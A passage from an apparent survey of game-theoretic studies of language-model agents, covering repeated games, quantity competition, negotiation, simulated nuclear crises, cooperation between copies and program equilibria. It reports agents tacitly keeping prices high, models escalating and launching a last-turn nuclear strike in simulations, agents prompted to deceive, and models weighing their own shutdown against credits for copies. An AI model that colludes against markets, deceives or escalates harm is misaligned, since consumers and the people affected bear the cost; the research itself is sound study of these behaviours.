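Akata and colleagues found a similar split between types of game in an earlier study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, and other models played repeated games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a survey of 15 comparisons between models and people, reports that Akata's models did particularly well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type, where self-interest is enough. They did worse than people in the battle of the sexes, which requires coordination.

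A player in that game can't work out from self-interest alone which of the two pure equilibria to aim for, so a model can understand the payoffs perfectly and still fail to coordinate. Newer models still have this difficulty. Affonso's models coordinated 62% to 85% of the time, and in the tests with the cat and the dog, more capable models were not reliably better at coordinating with strangers.

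### What the prompt supplies

Yao and colleagues show how much instructions can change a single model's play. They had Gemini Pro agents play two games whose equilibria they could calculate. One was Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In one version, two firms each earn 15 minus the total output on every unit they produce. In equilibrium, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If each produced 3.75 units, both would earn about 28.1, but either could then earn about 31.6 by raising its output to 5.625.

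In the other game, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium, and each gets half the capacity, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the net gain is 0.9.

Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff converged to the equilibrium. Agents prompted to maximise their total payoff over many rounds, without further advice, changed their actions slowly, and their results depended on where they started. A third prompt, for the network game, included an explanation that both agents gain if both bid less. It also included suggestions to bid well below the Nash equilibrium as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. Two agents with this prompt reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

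Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate in repeated games that are not zero-sum. But the third prompt described how to cooperate, so this result mainly shows that the model can follow such a plan, much as Kang's experiments did.

The researchers also examined the agents' written reasoning and found that fairness was central to it. They describe the agents as if each maximised

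$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \hat\pi_{i,j} - \frac{\gamma_i}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} (x_i - x_j)^2 ,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $\hat\pi_{i,j}$ is its estimate of agent $j$'s payoff, and $x_i$ is its action. The weight $\theta_i$ plays the same role as the θ above, and $\gamma_i$ penalises doing something different from the others. Both weights can change every round. In one Cournot run, both agents started at 5 units. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other soon followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, which corresponds to θ = 1.

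This is a description more than a test, because two adjustable weights can fit almost any single action. The end of the game is more informative. The fitted θ fell as the last round approached, and in that round an agent produced 5.25, exactly the best response to its partner's 4.5 in the previous round. An agent that cared about its partner's profit would have had no reason to stop caring as the game ended. The agents behaved more like players who cooperate as long as their partner can still reciprocate, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma.

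Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. With more than two agents, it broke down if they saw only the total of everyone's actions, even though that total is enough to calculate their own payoffs.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found high prices without showing firms each other's output. Their study appeared in January 2026, but the model it singles out, GPT-4, is much older. Each agent chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. It saw its own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formulas behind them. Against programs that always played the equilibrium or always played a best response to the previous round, the agents made close to optimal decisions. Against each other, they produced less than the equilibrium quantity, and prices sometimes reached twice the equilibrium level. (The abstract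 says "200% above" that level, which would be three times.)

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that poor optimisation can't be the reason, because the same agents did well against the programs and made nearly optimal investment decisions. This is good evidence that the agents could respond sensibly to a market, but weaker evidence that they colluded deliberately, since a best response is easier to find against a steady opponent than against another agent that is also experimenting. In markets with several firms, prices returned to the equilibrium level when the researchers made only the few largest firms play best responses.

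### When the agents can talk

In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The details match an April paper by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), whose five models all date from 2025. A buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a product for up to ten rounds, using binding offers and free-form messages. The buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum price were each hidden from the other side.

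Bargaining games in which each side has a private price limit can have many equilibria. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite also proved in 1983 that in such games, even perfectly rational agents will generally miss some mutually beneficial deals if trade is voluntary and unsubsidised. But a seller that accepts less than its own limit is making a mistake whatever it believes about the buyer. In negotiations where a mutually beneficial deal was possible, every model did this less than 1% of the time. Where none was possible, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with OpenAI's o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 negotiated with a copy of itself, neither side ever took a loss.

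The share of the available gains that a model captured depended heavily on how it bargained:

| Model | Gains captured as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Gains captured as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others, and then made large concessions. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but closed the fewest deals. The prompt gave every model the same advice, including to open aggressively, so the differences in the table come from the models, but the general style of bargaining comes partly from the prompt.

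Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied talk in a more hostile setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and at the same time chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The game has no known equilibrium, so the results can't be compared with one, but they show how the models used announcements and deadlines.

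At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once the conflict turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of them against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the final turn. As in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent had no later turn in which to retaliate. A random accident built into the simulation escalated the campaign to all-out nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. The sample is also small, at a dozen games per model.

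No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. In Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that training has made concessions harder to learn than escalation. The models may also have been playing a Cold War leader as fiction usually portrays one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what the models were trying to achieve besides winning the simulation.

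### Imprecise choices or shallow reasoning?

Economists who study people have long had alternatives to Nash equilibrium that predict particular kinds of mistakes. The two best known are quantal response equilibrium, in which players have correct beliefs about each other but choose imprecisely, and level-k reasoning, in which they choose the best response to wrong beliefs.

In the usual version of quantal response equilibrium, player $i$ takes action $a$ with probability

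$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,\, p_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_i(b,\, p_{-i})}} ,$$

where $u_i(a, p_{-i})$ is the expected payoff of $a$ given how the others really play, mistakes included. Better actions are more likely, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Level-k reasoning starts with a level-0 player, who typically chooses at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, random guesses average 50, so level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22 and level 3 guesses 15. People's first guesses average about 37. Teo cites a 2025 study in which models guessed about 18, between levels 2 and 3.

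Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and level-k reasoning predict different play in a version of matching pennies where player 1 wins 4 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and player 2's payoffs stay the same. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 still shows heads half the time, because this keeps player 2 indifferent between heads and tails, while player 2 shows heads 2/7 (29%) of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, the larger prize leads player 1 to show heads 64% of the time, and player 2 does so 37% of the time. A level-1 player 1 always shows heads, and a level-3 player 1 always shows tails.

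Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, measured depth of reasoning instead of distance from equilibrium. They tested 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 13 games, 30 times each. Their statistical model combines both theories by assuming that players have different levels of reasoning and that those at higher levels also choose more precisely. For each game, they estimated the average level, τ, that best explained a model's choices.

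DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini led most of the games, but the scores varied widely. In the basic competitive game, o1 scored highest, at 4.7. In the basic mixed-motive game, the type that includes the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 0.14, far below the 3.9 of Granite 3.1 MoE, a model with only three billion parameters.

The small model probably doesn't reason more deeply than o1. A player needs only one step of reasoning to see that defection has the higher payoff, and the statistical model can explain frequent cooperation only as random play. A model that cooperated on purpose would therefore score as if it hadn't reasoned at all. This explanation of o1's score is an inference, but it shows why one can't measure depth of reasoning without knowing the real payoffs.

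Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.1 to 4.3 in the basic competitive game and lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in the basic cooperation game. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), the version published at the NeurIPS conference, also found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve decisions.

These results don't show which theory fits language models better, because Jia and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two. It also wouldn't mean much if quantal response equilibrium fitted better than Nash equilibrium, because a researcher can always get nearly the Nash prediction from it by choosing a very large λ. A fairer test would estimate λ or the level in some games and use it to predict play in others. The scores in Jia and colleagues' study vary widely between games, which suggests that a depth estimated in one game would predict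 little about play in another.

Both theories also have trouble explaining cooperation. In a single prisoner's dilemma, quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1 predicts cooperation 23% of the time, and no value of λ predicts more than 50%. Level-k players at level 1 or above always defect. Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the last round is slightly higher than either theory allows with the stated payoffs.

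Level-k reasoning has described models' play best in guessing games. In Kim's experiment, the typical guesses of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku exactly matched those of level 0 and level 1. Teo also describes the Qwen 2.5 models as level-k players whose level depends on model size and stays the same throughout the game. But many standard games can't distinguish higher levels, because players at several levels choose the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) builds games in which every level has its own action, and uses them to test four models up to level 10.

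### Do the mistakes come from beliefs or from actions?

Researchers can also look inside the model for the source of its mistakes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* separates a model's observations, beliefs and actions. The experiments used Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B (2025) and gpt-oss 20B (2025). In one set of games, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that followed a fixed mixed strategy. The payoffs were random numbers, so the model couldn't have memorised the solution.

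To measure the model's beliefs, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activations. They also asked the model directly. The probes were usually more accurate than the model's own answers, so the activations contained information missing from those answers. But the internal beliefs became less reliable over time, and after ten rounds their changes matched those required by Bayes' rule less than half as closely as at the start.

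The link from beliefs to actions was also weak. A best response to the beliefs the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

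The 95% figure doesn't prove that the models held good beliefs and then ignored them. A probe can find information that a model never uses, and in this game a simple predictor based on the opponent's past actions did almost as well as the probe. The models did miss easy gains, though, because best responses to the beliefs they stated in words would also have beaten their own play.

The models' behaviour seems closer to quantal response, in which players make errors when choosing an action, than to level-k reasoning. But quantal response can't explain the models' label bias, because it assumes that mistakes depend only on payoffs. Models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A" and a much lower one when it was labelled "B", and the bias followed the letter when the researchers swapped the labels.

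The prompt also asked for only a single letter, so models had little room to reason in writing. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### Why the results conflict

The table compares the studies on the points where they differ most.

| Study | Models | Can the agents talk? | Horizon | Play |
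|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso, prisoner's dilemma | 25, up to early 2026 | No | Ten rounds, stated | From almost no cooperation to cooperation in the last round |
| Yao and colleagues | Gemini Pro, 2026 | No | One round or many, depending on the prompt | Equilibrium with the one-round prompt, cooperation with advice |
| Deshpande and Jacobson | GPT-4, 2023 | No | Many periods | Output below equilibrium |
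| Bergemann and colleagues | Five, all 2025 | Yes | At most ten rounds | Few losing deals, very unequal shares |
| Payne | Three, 2025 | Yes | With and without deadlines | Escalation, no concessions |

How language-model agents play depends most on the type of game. Recent models from different companies play similarly, and close to equilibrium, in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, or where one action is best whatever others do and hurts nobody. The same models play differently from one another in games where players can gain together, because the result depends on what they expect from each other and how much they pursue the stated payoff.

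In those games, the horizon and the instructions are the next most important influences on play. Gemini models played the equilibrium when told to consider only one round, and cooperated when given a longer horizon and advice on how to cooperate. In two independent studies, they stopped cooperating at the end of the game. Researchers using different prompts could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same model. Play also depends on the developer and version, and it changed from one Mini or Flash model to the next.

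The effect of communication remains unclear because the negotiations and nuclear crises, where the agents could talk, differ in almost every other way from the quantity games, where they could not. Isolating the effect would require running the same game with the same models, with and without messages.

Familiarity with a game may also affect how models play it. Teo argues in the survey that models reproduce textbook solutions to well-known games instead of calculating them, and predicts that they will make different kinds of mistakes from people in games that are not in their training text. Llama's poor results with random payoffs fit this argument, and GPT-5.4 mini's better results suggest that the weakness is shrinking in small games. A developer who wants to know how an agent will act in an unfamiliar market learns little from its play in the prisoner's dilemma, which appears many times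 in its training text.

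## What changes when the players are copies or can read each other's code?

The test for a Nash equilibrium is whether any player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a natural comparison for agents from two companies whose programmers have never met. For two copies of one model with the same prompt, a one-sided change may be impossible, because whatever would make the first copy cooperate instead of defecting would make the second do so too. Players that can read each other's code raise a related difficulty, since each can react to a change in the other's strategy before either acts.

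### Should a copy cooperate with a copy?

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a player that matches its choice with probability $q$, whether it cooperates or defects. If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 when the choices match and 0 when they don't, for an average of $3q$. If it defects, it gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, for an average of $5 - 4q$. Cooperating has the higher average when $3q > 5 - 4q$, which means $q > 5/7$, or about 71%. Against an exact copy, where $q = 1$, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

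This calculation treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the other player's, as in evidential decision theory. In causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. The agent can't influence the other player, who therefore cooperates with some fixed probability $r$ whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns $3r$ on average and defecting earns $5r + (1-r) = 1 + 4r$, which is always higher. Nash equilibrium also holds the other players' strategies fixed, so it leads to defection too.

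The dispute is old. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar player closely resembles Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or take a smaller prize as well, and a reliable predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it expected you to leave the smaller prize.

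Causal decision theorists can argue that anyone who saw the copy's choice and wanted the agent to do well would advise it to defect, whatever the copy chose. They can add that an action's being evidence of a good outcome is often a poor reason to take it. If you usually check the forecast, leaving your umbrella at home is evidence of a dry day, but it doesn't keep the rain away.

Evidential theorists can point out that copies that reason evidentially earn 3 each, while copies that reason causally earn 1 each, and that both kinds can work this out beforehand. A causal theorist will reply that the cooperators had cooperative partners and would have earned 5 by defecting against them. But an agent that acts on this reply will defect, and so will its exact copy. Exact copies can never reach the outcome worth 5, so it is odd to let that outcome settle the dispute. In functional decision theory,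 a more recent view, the two actions are logically linked because one procedure produces both.

Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in 1983 with an idea he called superrationality. He argued that players who all reason perfectly about the same symmetric problem must arrive at the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best when everyone gives it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that answer is to cooperate. His argument requires the players to know that they all reason this way, whereas the evidential calculation only requires a high enough $q$.

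A developer who writes one policy for both copies doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the choice of policy causes both actions. The provider in Shaki and colleagues' analysis, which told all its clients to cooperate, was in this position. The dispute remains open for an agent that decides for itself at run time.

It is also easy to overestimate $q$. Two unrelated agents that each cooperate 90% of the time will make the same choice in 82% of games (0.9² + 0.1²), which is above 5/7. But each cooperates 90% of the time whatever the other does, so one agent's choice is no evidence about the other's. A high rate of past agreement supports cooperation only if the other player would also have chosen differently had one's own choice been different.

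### How language models treat similar partners

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar their opponent's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The models played a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected when similarity wasn't mentioned. When told the similarity, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often giving the causal reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

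To describe this behaviour, the researchers propose an equilibrium concept with a similarity parameter $b$, the probability that the partner changes its strategy along with the player. In a symmetric two-player game, both players using strategy $s$ is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative $s'$,

$$u(s, s) \;\ge\; u\bigl(s',\; b\,s' + (1-b)\,s\bigr).$$

When $b = 0$, the partner never follows, and the condition is the one for a Nash equilibrium. When $b = 1$, the partner always follows, so $s$ must be the best strategy for both to share. With the payoffs in the experiment, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium once $b$ exceeds 1/2. $b$ differs from $q$ because a partner that never reacts may still match by chance. For example, if the partner follows half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the choices match three quarters of the time.

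The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated because they thought it would earn them more points. They seldom mentioned the total payoff to both players, but they appealed to superrationality more often as the stated similarity rose. Increasing the benefit of cooperation made models cooperate at lower levels of similarity, as the formula predicts, while multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no real difference.

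But the models were bad at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Most responded in much the same way even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely discounted such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. When the models rated their own similarity to others based on written reasoning, they gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. An opponent can exploit an agent that cooperates on these grounds just by claiming to be similar.

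Models may also favour copies for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had each of three models divide credits and tasks between itself and another model in a simulated economy, where an instance that runs out of credits shuts down. The prompt sometimes called the other model a "continuation" of the current instance and sometimes a "fork". Both descriptions said it duplicated the whole context, so an agent interested only in predictability should treat them alike. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork.

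In another condition, the models were told that the evaluation would be repeated many times and scored by average credits, which rewards a policy of helping one's copies. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Only Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its copies above credits for other models, which was the study's one sign of a model relying on its copies to act as it does. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can alter these results.

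Two other studies found more cooperation between similar agents. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 276 pairings of 23 models and found that cooperation rises with the similarity of their internal representations. Similar models may simply find it easier to coordinate. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues report that agents which plan ahead consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They attribute this to each agent treating its own decision as evidence about a similar partner, and propose replacing Nash equilibrium with an "embedded equilibrium". In the 2025 version of this theory, Meulemans and colleagues showed that mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. If agents believe that the others' actions are independent of their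 own, the condition for an embedded equilibrium reduces to a form of Nash equilibrium based on the agents' beliefs.

### When copies must act differently

Similarity helps in the prisoner's dilemma because the best outcome requires both players to do the same thing. But in the different-server game, two identical copies that follow a deterministic rule always send their jobs to the same server and get 0. Evidential reasoning doesn't help, because whichever server a copy picks, it should expect the other copy to pick it too.

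Randomising helps if each copy draws its own random numbers. The best rule they can share is to toss a coin, as in the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium. This gives each copy an average payoff of 1/2, and superrational players would choose it too. To do better, the copies need either something that distinguishes them, such as a serial number, or a shared coin toss, as in a correlated equilibrium.

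### Do copies beat the equilibrium?

In August 2026, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of problem in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They ran about 53,000 one-shot games among independent copies of a model, which could not communicate but were told that the others were the same model. The 13 models tested were two commercial systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two-player part had seven types of scored game with two to ten actions each. Each copy saw the payoffs, tried to maximise its own reward, and gave a probability for every action. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

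They scored each result by the players' total payoff, $a$. Let $N$ be the total in the symmetric equilibrium that is worst for the players, $O$ the best possible total and $W$ the worst possible. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a - N}{O - N} & \text{if } a \ge N, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a - N}{N - W} & \text{if } a < N, \end{cases}$$

so 1 is the best possible outcome and −1 the worst. Applying the formula to three of the small games shows what a score means.

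| Game | $N$ | $O$ | $W$ | Score if both take the same action | Score if both toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 (cooperate) or 0 (defect) | 0.63 |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 (stag) or 0 (hare) | −0.33 |
| Different-server game | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A score of zero corresponds to the worst symmetric equilibrium, so a positive score may mean only that the copies reached a better one. Two copies that both hunt the stag score 1, for example, but they are playing an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Likewise, in the paper's opening illustration, two agents get 3 and 2 instead of the 1.2 each that a mixed equilibrium would give them, but that outcome appears to be a pure equilibrium of the same game.

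In the prisoner's dilemma, a positive score exceeds every equilibrium, but players that choose at random also score above zero. Most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in that game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the battle of the sexes. The study used different payoffs and also included larger games, so the table's 0.63 isn't an exact benchmark for these results, but it shows that a middling score is weak evidence of cooperation.

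The two commercial models did best overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven game types and averaged at least 0.77 for every number of actions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in the other four types. Among the open models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and public goods games. Larger open models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

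Several open models failed badly when the copies had to choose different actions. Three Gemma models scored below −0.5 in such games, close to the −1 they would have scored if the copies always chose the same action. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes, where one copy has to give way to the other. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that knowing the other player is a copy helps when the copies need to match and can hurt when they need to differ.

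GPT-5.6 Luna also scores high in the games that require the copies to choose different actions. Copies with exactly the same information should not be able to do this, since their best symmetric strategy in a game like the different-server game scores 0. The likely explanation is that the experiment queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which could be enough for them to follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". This is an inference, and the researchers describe the copies as having no such number to break the tie.

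In a second part, which left out the commercial models because of their cost, two teams of two or three copies played each other. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best. They scored about 0.5 in games where agents should avoid crowding the same resource, while most other models scored below zero. With three actions, even these two stayed clearly above zero in only one type of game, in which each team has to reach a target number.

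The study didn't run the same games without telling players that the other player was a copy, so it can't show how much that information helped. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, being told this made GPT-5.2 give up the safe option for a signal that gave its partner no information.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium achieves cooperation without settling the dispute between evidential and causal reasoning. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which these programs are the strategies.

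Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma submit the program "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who changed gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by changing its program alone. A causal reasoner can accept this argument, because changing one's program causes the other program to act differently.

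This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the first program does. If two developers implement the same idea in different code, their programs will therefore fail to cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced a fix based on proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it (as explained by Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

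When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, which seems circular. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this by showing that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs.

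Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that the result still holds for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is large enough. They called such a program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also described CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, but they didn't know what the two programs would do against each other.

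In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a specific proof system, with a computer-checked proof. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Two programs that can each cooperate with others may therefore fail to cooperate with each other. The outcomes of some other pairs are still unknown because they depend on the length of the shortest proof that another program's search will fail.

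Another repair is for each program to simulate the other instead of proving things about it. If both programs always do this, the simulations never end. In Caspar Oesterheld's solution, the program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, some level of the simulation eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against this one, less than the 3 it could have got by cooperating.

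### What if the code is not the whole story?

All these programs rely on the code they read being the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues also studied players who see only part of each other's programs. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always make its program take a different action without changing what the opponent sees. For example, a player who knows which situations the other will test can cooperate in those and defect in the rest. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria in programs lead to the same outcomes as the pure equilibria in actions, so both players defect again in the prisoner's dilemma.

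Partial information can be enough for cooperation, though. In one experiment, a signal removed some of each program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity. The programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident of facing a program they would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold depends on the eight programs in the experiment and on the kind of signal.

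### Language models as programmers and readers

Reading arbitrary code is hard for ordinary programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three highest-placed programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

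They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other, in ten successive versions. In some prompts they told the model only to maximise its score, in others to do so without deception, and in others to deceive where useful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs inspected each other's code most in the first version. Later versions relied more on simple rules of reciprocity, which work without reading code. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, both the honest and the deceptive types could be stable.

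Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compared only three types of prompt, whereas the definition requires a search for the best program against each submitted one. Lin and colleagues come closer to such a search by having a language model write a response to the opponent's code and improve it using the scores and the results of software tests. They report that this method solves several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task.

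Glass used nine strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. The strategies took turns in which one could either share a sum equally with another or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and worked out each decision. The highest-scoring strategy was to share with those who would share with you. When this strategy meets a copy of itself, the text is consistent with both sharing and refusing to share, so the outcome depended on Claude, which decided on sharing.

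### Many program equilibria

Nash equilibrium still applies in these cases if players are treated as choosing programs instead of actions. In equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own program, but such a change can now affect what the opponent does. As in the folk theorem, this leaves many equilibria, even when the game lasts a single round. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among their eight programs when each could read the other's code. One group leads to full cooperation, one to full defection, and one to mutual cooperation in 11 out of 18 games.

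Some equilibria are also unequal. Suppose each player's program defects unless the other player's program is exactly the one it expects. When both match, player 1's program cooperates 80% of the time and player 2's always cooperates. Player 1 averages 3.4 and player 2 averages 2.4, but neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect and the player who switched would earn at most 1.

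Independent developers therefore still have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for.

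## How can one check whether real AI systems are in equilibrium?

One can check the prisoner's dilemma for equilibria by reading a table of four pairs of payoffs. Such a table can't be written in advance for two AI agents that negotiate contracts, because their strategies are whole policies and their payoffs emerge only when they negotiate. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers therefore run the agents against each other, build a table from the results and look for equilibria in it. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of such work on auctions, financial markets, computer security and recreational games.

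### Building the table

The analyst first chooses some candidate policies and decides how to score an outcome, for example by the profit of the company that owns the agent. The analyst then runs the policies against each other many times, enters the average payoffs in a table, and solves the game that the table defines. The next step is to look for a new policy that would do better against that solution. If the analyst finds one, they add it to the table and repeat the process.

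Suppose two companies each send an agent to negotiate, and each can choose between two policies, Soft and Firm. Each number is the payoff of the policy in its row.

| | Against Soft | Against Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 6 | 2 |
| Firm | 8 | 0 |

If the other company uses Soft with probability $p$, Soft earns $6p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 4p$ on average and Firm earns $8p$. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, so in the symmetric equilibrium both companies use each policy half the time and earn 4 on average. The game also has two unequal equilibria, in which one company uses Soft and earns 2 while the other uses Firm and earns 8.

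The players here are the companies, which choose between finished agents, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the agents are pursuing. Many experiments with language models were hard to interpret because they required that knowledge.

To check an existing market, the analyst also needs to know how common each policy is. If 80% of companies use Soft and 20% use Firm, a company using Soft earns 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 on average, and one using Firm earns 6.4. A company using Soft could gain 1.2 by switching, so this market is not in equilibrium. Its companies still earn more on average (5.44) than they would in the symmetric equilibrium.

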